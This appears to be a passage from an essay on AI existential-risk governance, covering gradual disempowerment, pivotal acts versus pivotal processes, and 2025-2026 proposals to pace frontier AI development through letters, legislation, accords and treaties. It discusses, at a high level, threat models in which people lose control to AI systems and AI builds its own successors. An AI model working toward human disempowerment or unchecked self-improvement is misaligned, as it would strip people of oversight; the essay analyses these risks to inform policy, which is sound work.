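The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls risks of this abrupt kind "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. A healthier society would have survived the same shock, even though the shock may look like the cause of the catastrophe.

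*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less leverage to make them do so. The changes reinforce one another. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies than to its citizens.

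Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that refuses to replace its managers with cheaper and better AI may lose to one that replaces them. No single AI system here is a pivotal agent in the sense of making the difference by itself. Removing one would change almost nothing, because another would do the same work, although removing all of them would prevent the outcome.

Expected value can show whether a series of setbacks included a decisive event. Suppose twenty setbacks each remove a tenth of the future's remaining expected value. Together they leave 12% of the original value. By Greaves's inequality with α at 50%, the whole series is an existential catastrophe but no single setback is. That assumes each setback comes as a surprise. If the first one made the other nineteen inevitable, and the evidence showed this, it would remove 88% of the expected value at once and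 the others would remove nothing more.

An accumulative catastrophe therefore lacks a decisive event only while people can still realistically change course. Without such an event, nobody gets a clear warning, so the catastrophe could be hard to stop. By the time the loss is obvious, people may no longer have the votes, jobs and bargaining power they would need to reverse it.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

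The idea of a pivotal act became less popular after 2022. In a 2023 post, *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Otto Barten wrote that the concept had gone "thoroughly out of fashion" and that leading labs, think tanks and governments were thinking about measures such as non-proliferation instead. He thought this left a gap in the case for alignment, since one safe superintelligence doesn't by itself stop anyone from building an unsafe one. In August 2025, he proposed what he considered a better version of the pivotal act in *We should think about the pivotal act again*. It is one of only three posts from 2025 listed on *Pivotal Acts*, LessWrong's page for the topic.

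By 2026, much of the debate was about "pacing". In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their reason for involving governments is close to Critch's. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop alone.

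The letter is neither a pivotal act nor a pivotal process, because its signatories asked for the option to buy time, and an option makes no difference unless somebody uses it. The letter lends some support to Critch's expectation that striking capabilities would change people's minds, though most of the people in question were already building the technology.

Amodei's September plan went further, with three steps that different actors have to take. The first is for companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and Anthropic committed to this by itself. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which requires government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.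 Amodei doesn't insist on this order.

In November, Amodei turned part of the plan into an outline for American legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on frontier AI development, partly to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

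*How to pace the US frontier*, a post from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing more exactly as moderating when developers in a particular jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. The jurisdiction matters. If American companies were nine months ahead of everyone else, a law that stopped them completely would delay the first dangerous AI by about nine months at most, unless it also slowed developers abroad. The post still suggests that it may be good to start in the US, although the same group had imagined international coordination coming first in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

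So far, governments have done much less than this. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. By early October, though, Trump was turning down calls for closer work with China (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Amodei's November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

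Some critics also object to who is making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Critch makes a similar complaint about AGI developers who plan to destroy other people's hardware. A limit on AI development can be a good idea even if the leading developer is the wrong one to set it. Amodei's legislation would partly answer the objection by letting the government enforce the limits, though a company that drafts the rules can still influence whom they hurt.

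The more ambitious alternatives are treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting progress in AI capabilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, offers language that major governments could adopt to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The drafters say they aren't policymakers and present the text as an illustration. Still, the draft shows that Yudkowsky's strict concept of a pivotal act is compatible with wanting many states to act together.

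The table judges each proposal by Arbital's standard for a pivotal act.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Act, process or neither? | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July open letter | employees ask, governments respond | neither, but it could start a process | no |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators and training delay | one company | acts | no |
| September accord | the White House and six companies | a small process | no, since nobody has to comply |
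| Amodei's proposed legislation | Congress, regulators and companies | a process that one state could start | only if it leads to something international or the time gained is decisive |
| A lasting treaty against superintelligence | most major governments | a process | yes, if it holds until people can build AI safely |

People who favour pivotal acts could object to the last row. They might argue that a pivotal act needn't be unilateral, so a moratorium that lasts long enough is one. Arbital's definition allows this, while Critch's excludes it because no single participant is sufficient to bring the moratorium about. This disagreement is largely about words, but there is also a practical one about enforcement. If governments can't maintain a moratorium for long with today's tools, they may need AI to monitor chips and protect computer systems. Using moderately capable AI for this, with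 everyone's agreement, would strengthen the treaty. A few officials who secretly used a superhuman AI to impose the moratorium would be acting unilaterally in the sense that worries Critch, even if they worked for a government.

A treaty would also make it harder to identify the moment when the future changed. If everyone expected the parties to comply, most of the improvement would come when they signed. But a country could sign and later build in secret, so if people doubted the parties would comply, most of the improvement would come over years of inspections in which nobody cheated.
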